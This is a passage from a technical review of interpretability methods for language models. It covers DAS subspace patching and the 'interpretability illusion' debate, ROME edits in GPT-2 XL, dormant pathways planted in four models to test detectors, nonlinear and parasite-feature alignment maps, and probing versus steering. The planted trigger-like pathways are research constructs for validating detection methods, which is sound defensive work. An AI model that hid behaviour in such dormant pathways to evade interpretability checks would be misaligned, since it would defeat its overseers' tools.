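Since Wn = 0, the null-space part n cannot add anything to the output directly. But it still contributes to the dot product v·Δ, which sets the size of the change. If the row-space part r is dormant, r·Δ is close to zero and the change is about (n·Δ)Wr. The difference between the two inputs along n then scales a change that reaches the output through r.

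Patching along n alone has no effect because W maps n to zero, and patching along r alone has almost none because the two activations hardly differ along r. If n has length cos α and r has length sin α, patching along their sum has an effect proportional to cos α sin α. This is largest at 45 degrees, where both lengths are about 0.71. In the MLP direction that DAS learned, the lengths were about 0.65 and 0.75.

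One test is to remove the null-space part, rescale the row-space part to length one, and patch along the result. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch relied on differences that the model discards in ordinary runs.

For the stream direction, the row space in this test is the subspace that the three name movers' queries read, and the null space is everything perpendicular to it.

### What the patches did

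| What the patch replaces | MLP: FLDD | MLP: interchange accuracy | Stream: FLDD | Stream: interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the null-space part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the stream direction's. If the logits respond linearly to the patch, the formula above implies that differences in the null space account for roughly five sixths of the MLP direction's effect. The MLP direction's null-space part must have 0% effect because W maps it to zero. The stream direction's null-space part can have some effect because components other than the name movers take input from the stream.

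The −8% is stronger evidence against the MLP direction. Replacing the MLP's entire activation with its activation on the prompt with the other name order makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. So the MLP's natural response to name order does not push the model towards the same answer as the learned direction does.

Makelov and colleagues also measured the MLP's output along the gradient direction, the direction in the residual stream that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. This output normally depended only weakly on name order, but after the patch the dependence was strong and reversed.

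One dimension might be too few to capture how the MLP represents position, so they repeated the test with 100-dimensional subspaces. The MLP subspace reached an FLDD of 62%. They then split each of its basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts and patched all the parts as separate directions. The new directions still cover the whole original subspace, but differences in the null space can no longer change the activation's row-space component. The MLP subspace's FLDD fell to 17%, while the same split changed the residual stream subspace's FLDD only from 190% to 200%.

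In another control, they used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the usual length. They trained a direction on the random MLP's activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original MLP direction had. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so DAS can find an effective direction here regardless of what the MLP has learned.

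The stream direction passed several further checks. About 91% of its length lies in the subspace that the name movers' queries read, compared with half for a random direction. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction is 0.78, versus about 0.04 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads are the only heads whose output along the stream direction depends on name order, which fits what Wang and colleagues found about the circuit.

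### Why a direction can have more effect than the whole activation

Patching the stream direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the entire stream. Makelov and colleagues had noticed that the stream direction also had more effect than the gradient direction, and suggested that it influences heads other than the three name movers. But that does not explain why patching one direction had more effect than patching the entire stream, which includes that direction.

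Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a general explanation. Let w be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation. To first order, patching along a direction d of length one has the effect

(d·w)(d·Δ).

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction's effect can therefore exceed that total only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

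In the network with three hidden units, w is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is a multiple of (1, 0, 1). The direction with the largest patching effect lies halfway between them, at about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching along it changes the output 2.08 times as much as replacing the entire hidden activation. DAS would move towards this direction if its objective kept rewarding larger effects, as the logit difference does.

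Patching the stream direction affects the output more than patching the whole stream does, so it pushes the output further than the model's own response to name order. The larger effect is therefore not evidence that the direction isolates name position more cleanly, though it doesn't undermine the other evidence for that direction. The mismatch is much larger for the MLP direction, since patching the whole MLP has an effect of the opposite sign.

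### How common such directions might be

Makelov and colleagues expect to find similar directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. If the components communicate along a direction s, the neuron activation W⁺s makes the MLP write along s, because the down-projection W has full rank. W⁺s is the part of the MLP direction that can affect the output. If the MLP plays no role in the task, its activations along W⁺s should hardly vary with the property.

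The other ingredient is a direction in the null space that varies with the property. The MLP's neurons receive this information from the stream, but the nonlinear function could destroy it. To test this, Makelov and colleagues added or subtracted a random direction in the stream and trained a linear classifier on the neurons to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the change was 10% of the stream's length, and 87% of the time when it was 1%. The null space takes up three quarters of the neurons' dimensions, so it is likely to contain much of this information.

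This gives a reason to expect such directions, but it doesn't measure how often they mislead researchers. Grant and colleagues have since studied hidden pathways that other kinds of intervention can activate.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the algebra and agree that such directions will be common, but they regard them as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. (Geiger is also a co-author of the ICLR version of the paper, which still uses the word "illusion".)

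Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the row-space test also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the network with three hidden units, the third unit carries the input, so (0, 0, 1) should pass. But its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the remaining (0, −0.4, 0.8) lies in the null space of w₂. When they patched along the row-space part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction kept 20% of its effect.

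This figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its reduced length of 0.45. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40%, twice as much as the accepted direction. If we rescale both parts to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, both directions keep 100%. (The reply states in a footnote that rescaling would make the accepted direction look worse, but this appears to be a mistake.)

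In both versions, the test does not distinguish the illusory direction from the other one, so Wu and colleagues are right that it cannot justify calling a direction illusory in this network. The network has only one output, so its row space is a single line, and the row-space parts of both directions lie on that line. The row space of GPT-2 small's down-projection has 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions there, but the example shows that failing the test does not prove that a direction is illusory.

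Wu and colleagues also explain why a good direction might have a large null-space part. A network's inputs produce only certain activations, and these can vary partly along the null space, because variation there doesn't affect the next matrix's output. In the example, the activations vary along (1, 0, 1), although the output doesn't depend on the first unit. A direction that describes how a network's activations vary will usually include some variation that the next matrix discards.

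Wu and colleagues are also unconvinced by the experiment on names. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these prompts right, yet patching along the MLP direction produced the predicted answer in only 4.2% of cases. By comparison, DAS reached around 85% in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied how the language model Alpaca solves a reasoning task. They therefore interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They repeated the experiment and got similar accuracies, 70% for the stream and 4% for the MLP.

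They add that FLDD can make a negligible change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the other name taking the rest, the FLDD is about 50%. The warning is fair, but it doesn't describe the MLP direction well. On a prompt with the average logit difference of 3.3, the right name is 27 times as probable as the other, and an FLDD of 46.7% reduces this to about 6 times.

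Low accuracy in one component is also weak evidence that the component is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. The output of all the layer's heads together scored 48%. By the standard they apply to the MLP, DAS would have found no relevant structure in either S-inhibition head.

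### Rotated axes and cancelling effects

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this dispute. In an appendix, they describe their three-unit network in terms of a different set of perpendicular directions:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2, which now carries the input to the output;
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output;
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which is 0 on every input but would change the output if it had another value.

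Under this description, the third unit is the misleading direction, since it combines the disconnected and dormant directions. The network computes the same function under both descriptions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between faithful and illusory directions is artificial in this example.

They argue that it is less artificial in a transformer. To make the MLP direction look like the one that really carries name position, one would have to mix the MLP's neurons with entries of the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between components meaningful because different components tend to have different functions. For example, attention heads perform most of the computation in tasks that manipulate names in the prompt, while researchers have mostly linked MLPs to recalling facts and common word pairs. This is a reasonable preference for simple explanations,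 but it doesn't prove that no useful explanation crosses those boundaries.

One can also defend the MLP direction without crossing them, by proposing that the MLP has two subspaces that both carry name position but whose effects cancel. In the three-unit network, changing the input from 1 to 5 changes the output by +4 through (1, 1, 0)/√2 and by −4 through (1, −1, 0)/√2. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing x − x + x. Patching only one of the two directions breaks the cancellation, but patching the whole activation preserves it.

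Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out for any particular MLP. Opposing effects do occur in real models, where some attention heads counteract others. But they find it implausible that strong effects would cancel almost exactly in many places. Their argument predicts a suitable direction in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task, because circuits for specific tasks usually involve few components. The experiment with random weights supports them, because a random MLP could not have learned to carry name position.

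Whichever description one prefers, the MLP as a whole doesn't help GPT-2 small choose the wrong name when the name order changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of every learned direction with that of the whole activation. They leave open whether to call a larger effect from the direction an illusion, but the comparison shows how much of the effect the model produces by itself, which for the MLP direction is none. Wu and colleagues say they would regard well-supported cases of this kind as evidence of latent causal structure. Such structure concerns what an intervention can make the model do, which is compatible with the model not using the MLP direction on ordinary prompts.

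### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

In a second demonstration, Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They took 40 pairs of facts that the model got right, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in the space of an MLP's neuron activations so that patching it at the last token of one subject made the model give the other subject's answer.

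The patches often changed the answer across a wide range of layers. Patching only the direction's row-space part removed this effect, and patching the entire MLP activation barely changed the logits. Makelov and colleagues report in the ICLR version that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the direction's null-space part and about 0.4 with its row-space part. The activations therefore differed mostly in ways that the down-projection discards.

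These patches closely resemble ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for editing a model's knowledge that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME changes one MLP's down-projection from W to W + abᵀ, which adds (b·h)a to the MLP's output when the neuron activations are h. It chooses b so that b·h is 1 for the subject's typical activation and small on average for other activations, and a so that the model gives the new answer.

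A patch also adds a vector, (v·Δ)Wv, to the MLP's output. For any patch from A into B, a rank-one edit has exactly the same effect at the patched token if a is this vector and b has a dot product of 1 with B's activation. Unlike the patch, the edit applies at every token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

They also went in the other direction and approximated each ROME edit with an intervention on the neurons. The intervention replaces h with h − (v·h)v, where v can have any length and has the form

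v = αW⁺a + u, with u in the null space of W.

The first term makes the MLP write along a, as ROME does. The second doesn't affect what the MLP writes, so the researchers could choose it to make v·h as nearly proportional to b·h as possible. Between layers 20 and 35, the approximations were very similar to the original edits.

They measured success by the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. When they removed the null-space term u, every score fell below 0.001, so the interventions depended almost entirely on activation differences that the unedited model discards.

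This could explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that rank-one edits can change a fact even in layers where other experiments suggest the model does not store it. An edit needs only some variation that identifies the subject and a way to write the new answer to the residual stream. Most MLPs between where the model first processes the subject and where it produces the answer probably offer both. People editing a model don't have to avoid dormant pathways, since they want to change the model, but a successful edit does not show that the edited layer stored the fact.

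Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues used DAS here to learn each direction from a single pair of facts, then tested it on the same pair. DAS can then succeed by finding any direction that makes the model return the other fact's answer, and such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did with the names.

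The objection is sound if the goal is to learn how GPT-2 XL represents locations. It is weaker against the conclusion about editing, because ROME also changes one fact at a time, and the experiment that removed u from the approximated edits did not use DAS. However, the rewrite score in that experiment covers only the edited fact, so it can't show whether the approximations change related facts in the same way as the original edits.

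## Hidden pathways planted in four language models

The dispute over the MLP direction was hard to settle because nobody knew in advance which mechanism made a given patch succeed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) removed that uncertainty by adding artificial pathways to four language models. The pathways stay inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, but an intervention can activate them. Switching the pathways off then shows which successful interventions depended on them.

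DAS often learned directions that worked mainly through the planted pathways. Measuring how unusual the patched activation was did not detect these cases, but a test on later layers did when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range.

### Interventions produce activations that the model would not

Patching combines parts of two activations, and the combination may be unlike anything the model produces on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two activations on its edge, a source c + (r, 0) and a target c + (0, r). Replacing the target's first coordinate with the source's gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

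√(r² + r²) = √2 r ≈ 1.41 r.

The patched activation lies well outside the disc, although both original activations belong to the class. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. The only convex regions that also contain every activation made by swapping coordinates between two of their points are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. DAS patches along rotated axes, so a box's sides would have to be parallel to those axes instead.

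Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested three interventions: adding a mean difference, replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and patching with DAS. They measured the divergence with the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into another. For all three interventions, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This shows that such divergence is common, but it does not make the interventions invalid.

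### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence cannot affect the output. Let ψ be everything the network computes from an activation onwards, and let X be a set of activations. The behavioural null space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

If ψ is a single matrix, this set is its ordinary null space. For a nonlinear network, the set depends on X and need not be a subspace. The neuron from the first section, for example, computes max(0, h₁ + h₃ − 5). If X is the single activation (3, 1, 1), the set for this neuron contains (0.5, 0, 0) but not (2, 0, 0).

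Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it does not undermine the claim the experiment is meant to support. Divergence within the behavioural null space is harmless to most claims about the output, but it can undermine some claims about the steps in between. For example, adding a vector from a matrix's null space to the matrix's input changes the individual products of weights and entries, even though their sums stay the same. Divergence outside the behavioural null space can be harmless too. If later layers respond only to the sign of a value, patching in an unusual combination of values with the same signs does not mislead anyone about which directions matter.

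Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds up three hidden units and answers "A" if the sum is positive. The third unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). It is 0 on all four natural activations (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B.

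The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0, so the answer changes to "A" only because of a unit that no natural input activates. Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that the mean difference captures how the network recognises class A.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations. The sum falls to 0 and the answer is no longer "A", which they take to confirm that the divergence caused the change. But that point is the average of the two class A activations, and the network does not assign it to class A. So the network does not necessarily treat a point between natural activations as natural.

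A hidden pathway can also have effects that an experiment doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces "A" when a separate context value is below 0.75 and a third answer, "C", when it is higher. On natural activations, no context value below 1 produces "C". A researcher who tested only low context values would not see the intervention produce "C", and testing every context is impossible in a language model.

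### Training DAS to stay near natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS called the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose that a patch should produce an activation with the value u for one variable and w for another. They average natural activations that have those two values and call the average h_CL. For a patched activation ĥ, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

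where cos is the cosine similarity. Training minimises this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, together with the usual error in the output.

On a reasoning task that earlier researchers had studied in Alpaca, small weights on the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes and two relevant directions, Grant and colleagues then applied a version of the penalty only to the subspaces that DAS had learned. Training with this penalty alone, without the output error, cut the distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%.

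The penalty also helped when Grant and colleagues learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. But the network was very simple, and the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway and that they have no general way to recognise harmful divergence.

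### Building pathways that ordinary prompts never activate

Liu and Chen needed models in which they knew the mechanism behind each success. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. They tested the models on two tasks, each with a choice between two words. In the subject-verb agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen kept only the prompts that a model answered correctly with a logit difference above 1.

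Each intervention changes the residual stream at the subject or at the last token. The planted units act in a later layer, at the last token. A unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the normalised input to that layer's MLP, u is a direction of length one, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs exactly 0 on all of them. Suppose u·x never exceeds 4 on the benchmark and its standard deviation is 1. With b = 4.5, an intervention that raises u·x to 5.5 gives the unit an output of 1. In most of the experiments, Liu and Chen scaled the units so that an overshoot of one standard deviation changes the logit difference by about 3, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 20.

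They planted 24 units at a time. For half of them, u lies among the directions along which x varies most, so an intervention can activate them by pushing a natural change too far. For the other half, u lies among the directions along which x hardly varies, much like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. The units affect the output in one of four ways:

- Silent pathways are new units that write directly to the residual stream.
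- Hijacking pathways add their output to one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread it over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and keep each neuron within the range it has on natural prompts, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. The interventions included patching whole activations, adding mean differences at various strengths, and applying several versions of DAS. After each one, they switched off the planted units. If the intervention had produced the intended answer but no longer did with those units off, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

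### Distance from natural activations is a poor warning sign

Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes lie further from natural activations than other successes do, as one might expect if hidden pathways respond to unnatural activations. They used two distances from earlier research: the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the local-PCA distance, which fits a flat surface through nearby natural activations and measures how far the altered activation lies from it.

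They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen success of the other kind. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any model or task.

Interventions that succeeded through the planted pathways often stayed closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small changes alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often requires larger ones. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways, and interventions that used weaker pathways might not have stayed closer. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions, the distances helped somewhat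 to detect heavy reliance on the pathways, with scores of 0.53 to 0.84. But researchers draw conclusions from successful interventions, where the distances were least useful.

Grant and colleagues had proposed a more causal test. It isolates the part of the altered activation that lies off the natural surface, adds that part to other natural activations, and measures whether the output changes. The test worked well in a small artificial network. When Liu and Chen set each detector to catch 90% of the pernicious cases, this test flagged only 4% of harmless changes in a null space, while the distances flagged at least 93%. In the language models, the test's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

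### Restoring later neurons to their usual range

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the layers after the intervention. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record each later MLP neuron's range at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Run the model with the intervention, and note which answer it gives and by what logit margin.
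3. Repeat the run while clamping every later neuron to its range for that answer, and measure how much of the margin disappears.

The score is the margin lost to clamping divided by the median margin on natural prompts. If an intervention gives a margin of 5, clamping reduces it to 1, and the natural median is 4, the score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Changes in a null space don't affect the later neurons, so clamping has nothing to correct and the score is zero. A second version first moves each layer's activation onto a flat surface through similar natural activations, which can correct unusual combinations of values as well as unusual single values.

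The table shows the range of average AUROC scores across the four models, counting only successful interventions.

| Detector | Gender, single units out of range | Agreement, single units out of range | Gender, in-range pathways | Agreement, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.43 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Test by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.46–0.59 |
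| HPC with clamping | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC with projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

Clamping works well on silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, all of which push single units out of their usual range. The experiment's design partly explains this result. A silent unit's natural range is exactly zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to label the successes. They treat these results as an upper bound on how well the detector would do elsewhere.

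Clamping is unreliable on in-range pathways, which are the harder test. Projection raises the score to at least 0.73 for both Pythia models on both tasks, and for Qwen on agreement. On the gender task, it reaches only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where no detector did much better than guessing.

The exact scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, so averages over many configurations deserve more weight than any single result.

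### DAS learns to use the planted pathways

The training objective of DAS does not favour the model's own mechanism. To measure the consequences, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways, then tested it on new pairs of prompts. The table covers the three families that push single units out of range and shows the share of DAS's successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the logit margin.

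| Model | Gender task | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

This measure is less strict than the label for wrong-mechanism successes. If turning the pathways off reduces a margin from 4 to 1.5, the pathways supplied most of the margin, but the answer stays the same. Some of these interventions would therefore have succeeded without the pathways. Even so, a high success rate on the gender task was weak evidence of how the models normally choose a pronoun.

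The difference between the tasks suggests that DAS uses planted pathways mainly when they are easier to use than the model's own signal. Liu and Chen describe the model's own signal for agreement as strong, and in GPT-2 DAS mostly did not use the planted pathway on that task. DAS also made less use of in-range pathways, which dominated only 6 to 25% of its successes on the gender task.

In a stricter test, DAS could not use the 32 directions along which the activations vary most, or the direction it had learned on the unmodified model. These directions are the most likely to carry the model's own signal. On the gender task, DAS still changed the answer in 8 to 26% of cases when single units could leave their range, and the planted pathways dominated 76 to 100% of those successes. On the agreement task in the Pythia models, the planted pathways dominated only 20 to 51% of successes, so part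 of the natural signal probably lies outside the excluded directions.

Liu and Chen also tried a penalty during training, as Grant and colleagues had, but applied it to the activations of later MLPs. On the gender task in GPT-2, the planted pathway dominated at least 98.5% of successes with ordinary DAS and under 5% with the penalty. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The model's own mechanism was therefore available to ordinary DAS, which had learned to use the planted pathway because its objective did not distinguish between the two.

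The penalty did not fix restricted DAS. With it, restricted DAS succeeded less often on the gender task, but the planted pathways still dominated at least 92% of the remaining successes. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only in GPT-2 and did not compare it with the counterfactual latent loss. Their results on distance, however, give some reason to doubt that a penalty at the patched layer would be enough.

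### Searching unmodified models for the same pattern

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen applied HPC to the original models. They counted successful interventions with a score above 1, which means that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. They included the name task from the earlier sections for all models except Pythia-1.4B.

For ordinary patching, mean differences and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes exceeded this threshold in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. Restricted DAS gave no sign of hidden pathways in Pythia-6.9B either. When it excluded only the strongest direction of variation and the original DAS direction, it succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks, and none of those successes scored above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues' point, in their reply to Makelov and colleagues, that success outside a few main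 directions can simply mean that the model's real signal extends beyond them.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one direction of variation excluded, 49 of restricted DAS's 154 successes on agreement scored above 1, and with four excluded, 47 of 155 did. All of these were at the last token, where ordinary patches and mean differences produced no such cases. On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12%, respectively. The responsible neurons are active on natural prompts, so the interventions had pushed them too far rather than activating neurons that are normally silent.

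These are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes. There is no planted pathway here to switch off, and clamping may exaggerate the dependence because later layers react to it. Restricted DAS succeeded in only 6% of attempts on agreement, so these candidates make up only about 2% of all attempts. When Liu and Chen excluded 32 directions, only 2 of 55 successes scored above 1.

They applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways to find out what the check could miss. It caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when single units left their range, but at most 2.6% when the pathways were in-range. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that push single units out of range, but almost no evidence against in-range ones. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through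 attention. In the two largest models, it covers only every second layer.

### Flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm

DAS can mislead even though it only rotates the activations before patching. Some researchers want more flexible transformations because models may represent some variables nonlinearly. Any such transformation is called an alignment map, and the experimenter reverses it after patching, as DAS reverses its rotation.

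*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this test is uninformative when the map is unrestricted, because the map itself can do the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. Under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some map aligns the two perfectly. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it. The first means that an activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it. The second means that the map can turn the patched coordinates into an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

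The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but in practice this was unnecessary. On the name task, a nonlinear map reached 100% interchange accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing about names. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a rotation roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

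This is a reason to keep maps simple, but a linear map could miss a variable that the model represents nonlinearly. The paper finds no principled way to balance the two risks. Researchers had already faced the same trade-off with probes.

Testing the map on inputs unlike those used in training is a partial safeguard. When the training and test sets contained different names, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the related argument that an explanation meant to cover unobserved behaviour cannot use just any mapping. They expect the right restrictions to vary by task and kind of system, so they do not defend linear maps in every case.

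*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights as another safeguard, and comparing the results. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics appeared to detect responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper lists similar false findings from probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods. This comparison would have revealed the problem with the nonlinear maps on the name task, because they also succeeded on a random network.

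Neither safeguard is enough for linear methods. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small had a substantial effect on prompts with new names and a new template, and the DAS directions that relied on planted pathways worked on new pairs of prompts.

### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a small step beyond rotation already causes problems. Their maps rotate the activation and then apply an invertible matrix to two of the resulting coordinates. With a rotation, patching reads the difference between two activations along a direction v and writes the change along the same v. With an invertible matrix, it can read along one vector, p, and write along another, q. If Δ is the source activation minus the target activation, patching adds

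(p·Δ)q, where p·q = 1.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model uses only the second coordinate to choose a verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and Δ, the "woman" activation minus the "man" activation, is (2, 0). Patching the "man" activation along the rotated direction (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between the two verbs. With p = (1, 0.5) and q = (0, 2), p·Δ = 2, so patching adds 2q = (0, 4) and gives (−1, 3). The model then chooses "are", even though both subjects are singular.

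Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, because it links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that changes the output, although the model does not connect the two. They trained such maps in Pythia-1B to make the subject's gender control the verb's number, and the maps changed the verbs more reliably than rotations did. No competent English model should follow that rule, so the maps' success cannot reflect the model's normal computation.

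The second case is more troubling because the hypothesis is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might represent whether to carry a one into the tens column. Rotations had not revealed such a variable, but the more flexible map revealed directions that changed the tens digit as predicted. A plot of the two coordinates showed the same pattern as in the gender case, with one diagonal separating sums with a carry from sums without one and the perpendicular diagonal determining how the answer changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output.

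Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered Llama's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. The model may still use the subspace, since other components may have compensated for its removal. It might also represent the carry nonlinearly. But the successful patches are not good evidence that Llama uses these directions to carry a one.

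Sutter and colleagues regard the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found as a special case of parasite features. In general, neither direction has to be dormant or lie in a null space. The model may use the second direction all the time, as it does when choosing between "is" and "are". The patched activation could then resemble one the model produces on other inputs, and every later neuron could stay within its usual range. HPC would probably miss this, because everything after the patch could follow the model's normal route to a plural verb.

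## Why directions that detect a concept often fail to change the output

A direction can separate inputs that have a concept from inputs that lack it, yet hardly change the output when added to the activation. This is the opposite of the problem with parasite features, which change the output without reflecting how the model works. Sometimes a direction that detects a concept has little effect because the model doesn't use the information, as erasing phrase boundaries from BERT suggested. But this also happens with concepts that do affect the output, because the best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the best one for producing it.

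Suppose an activation is (c + n, n), where c is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and n is unrelated to sentiment. A probe with weights (1, −1) computes (c + n) − n = c, so it detects sentiment perfectly. The difference between the class means is (2, 0), and adding it to a negative review's activation gives the activation of a positive review with the same n. Adding the probe's weights also raises the probe's output from −1 to 1, but it raises the first entry by only 1 instead of 2 and lowers the second by 1. A later layer that responds to the first entry therefore gets half the intended change, and one that reads n from the second entry gets n − 1.

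### The effect of a small step has three factors

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva measure a concept by the total probability of a list of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. They split the effect of a small step on this probability into three factors.

Let J be the Jacobian from the activation to the logits. A short step of length α along a direction v changes the logits by Δz ≈ αJv. Softmax then changes the probability pᵢ of each token by

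Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ).

A token therefore becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the average, where the average weights each token by its probability. In matrix form, Δp ≈ FΔz, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Let r be a vector with a 1 for every token on the concept's list and a 0 for every other token. The concept's total probability changes by

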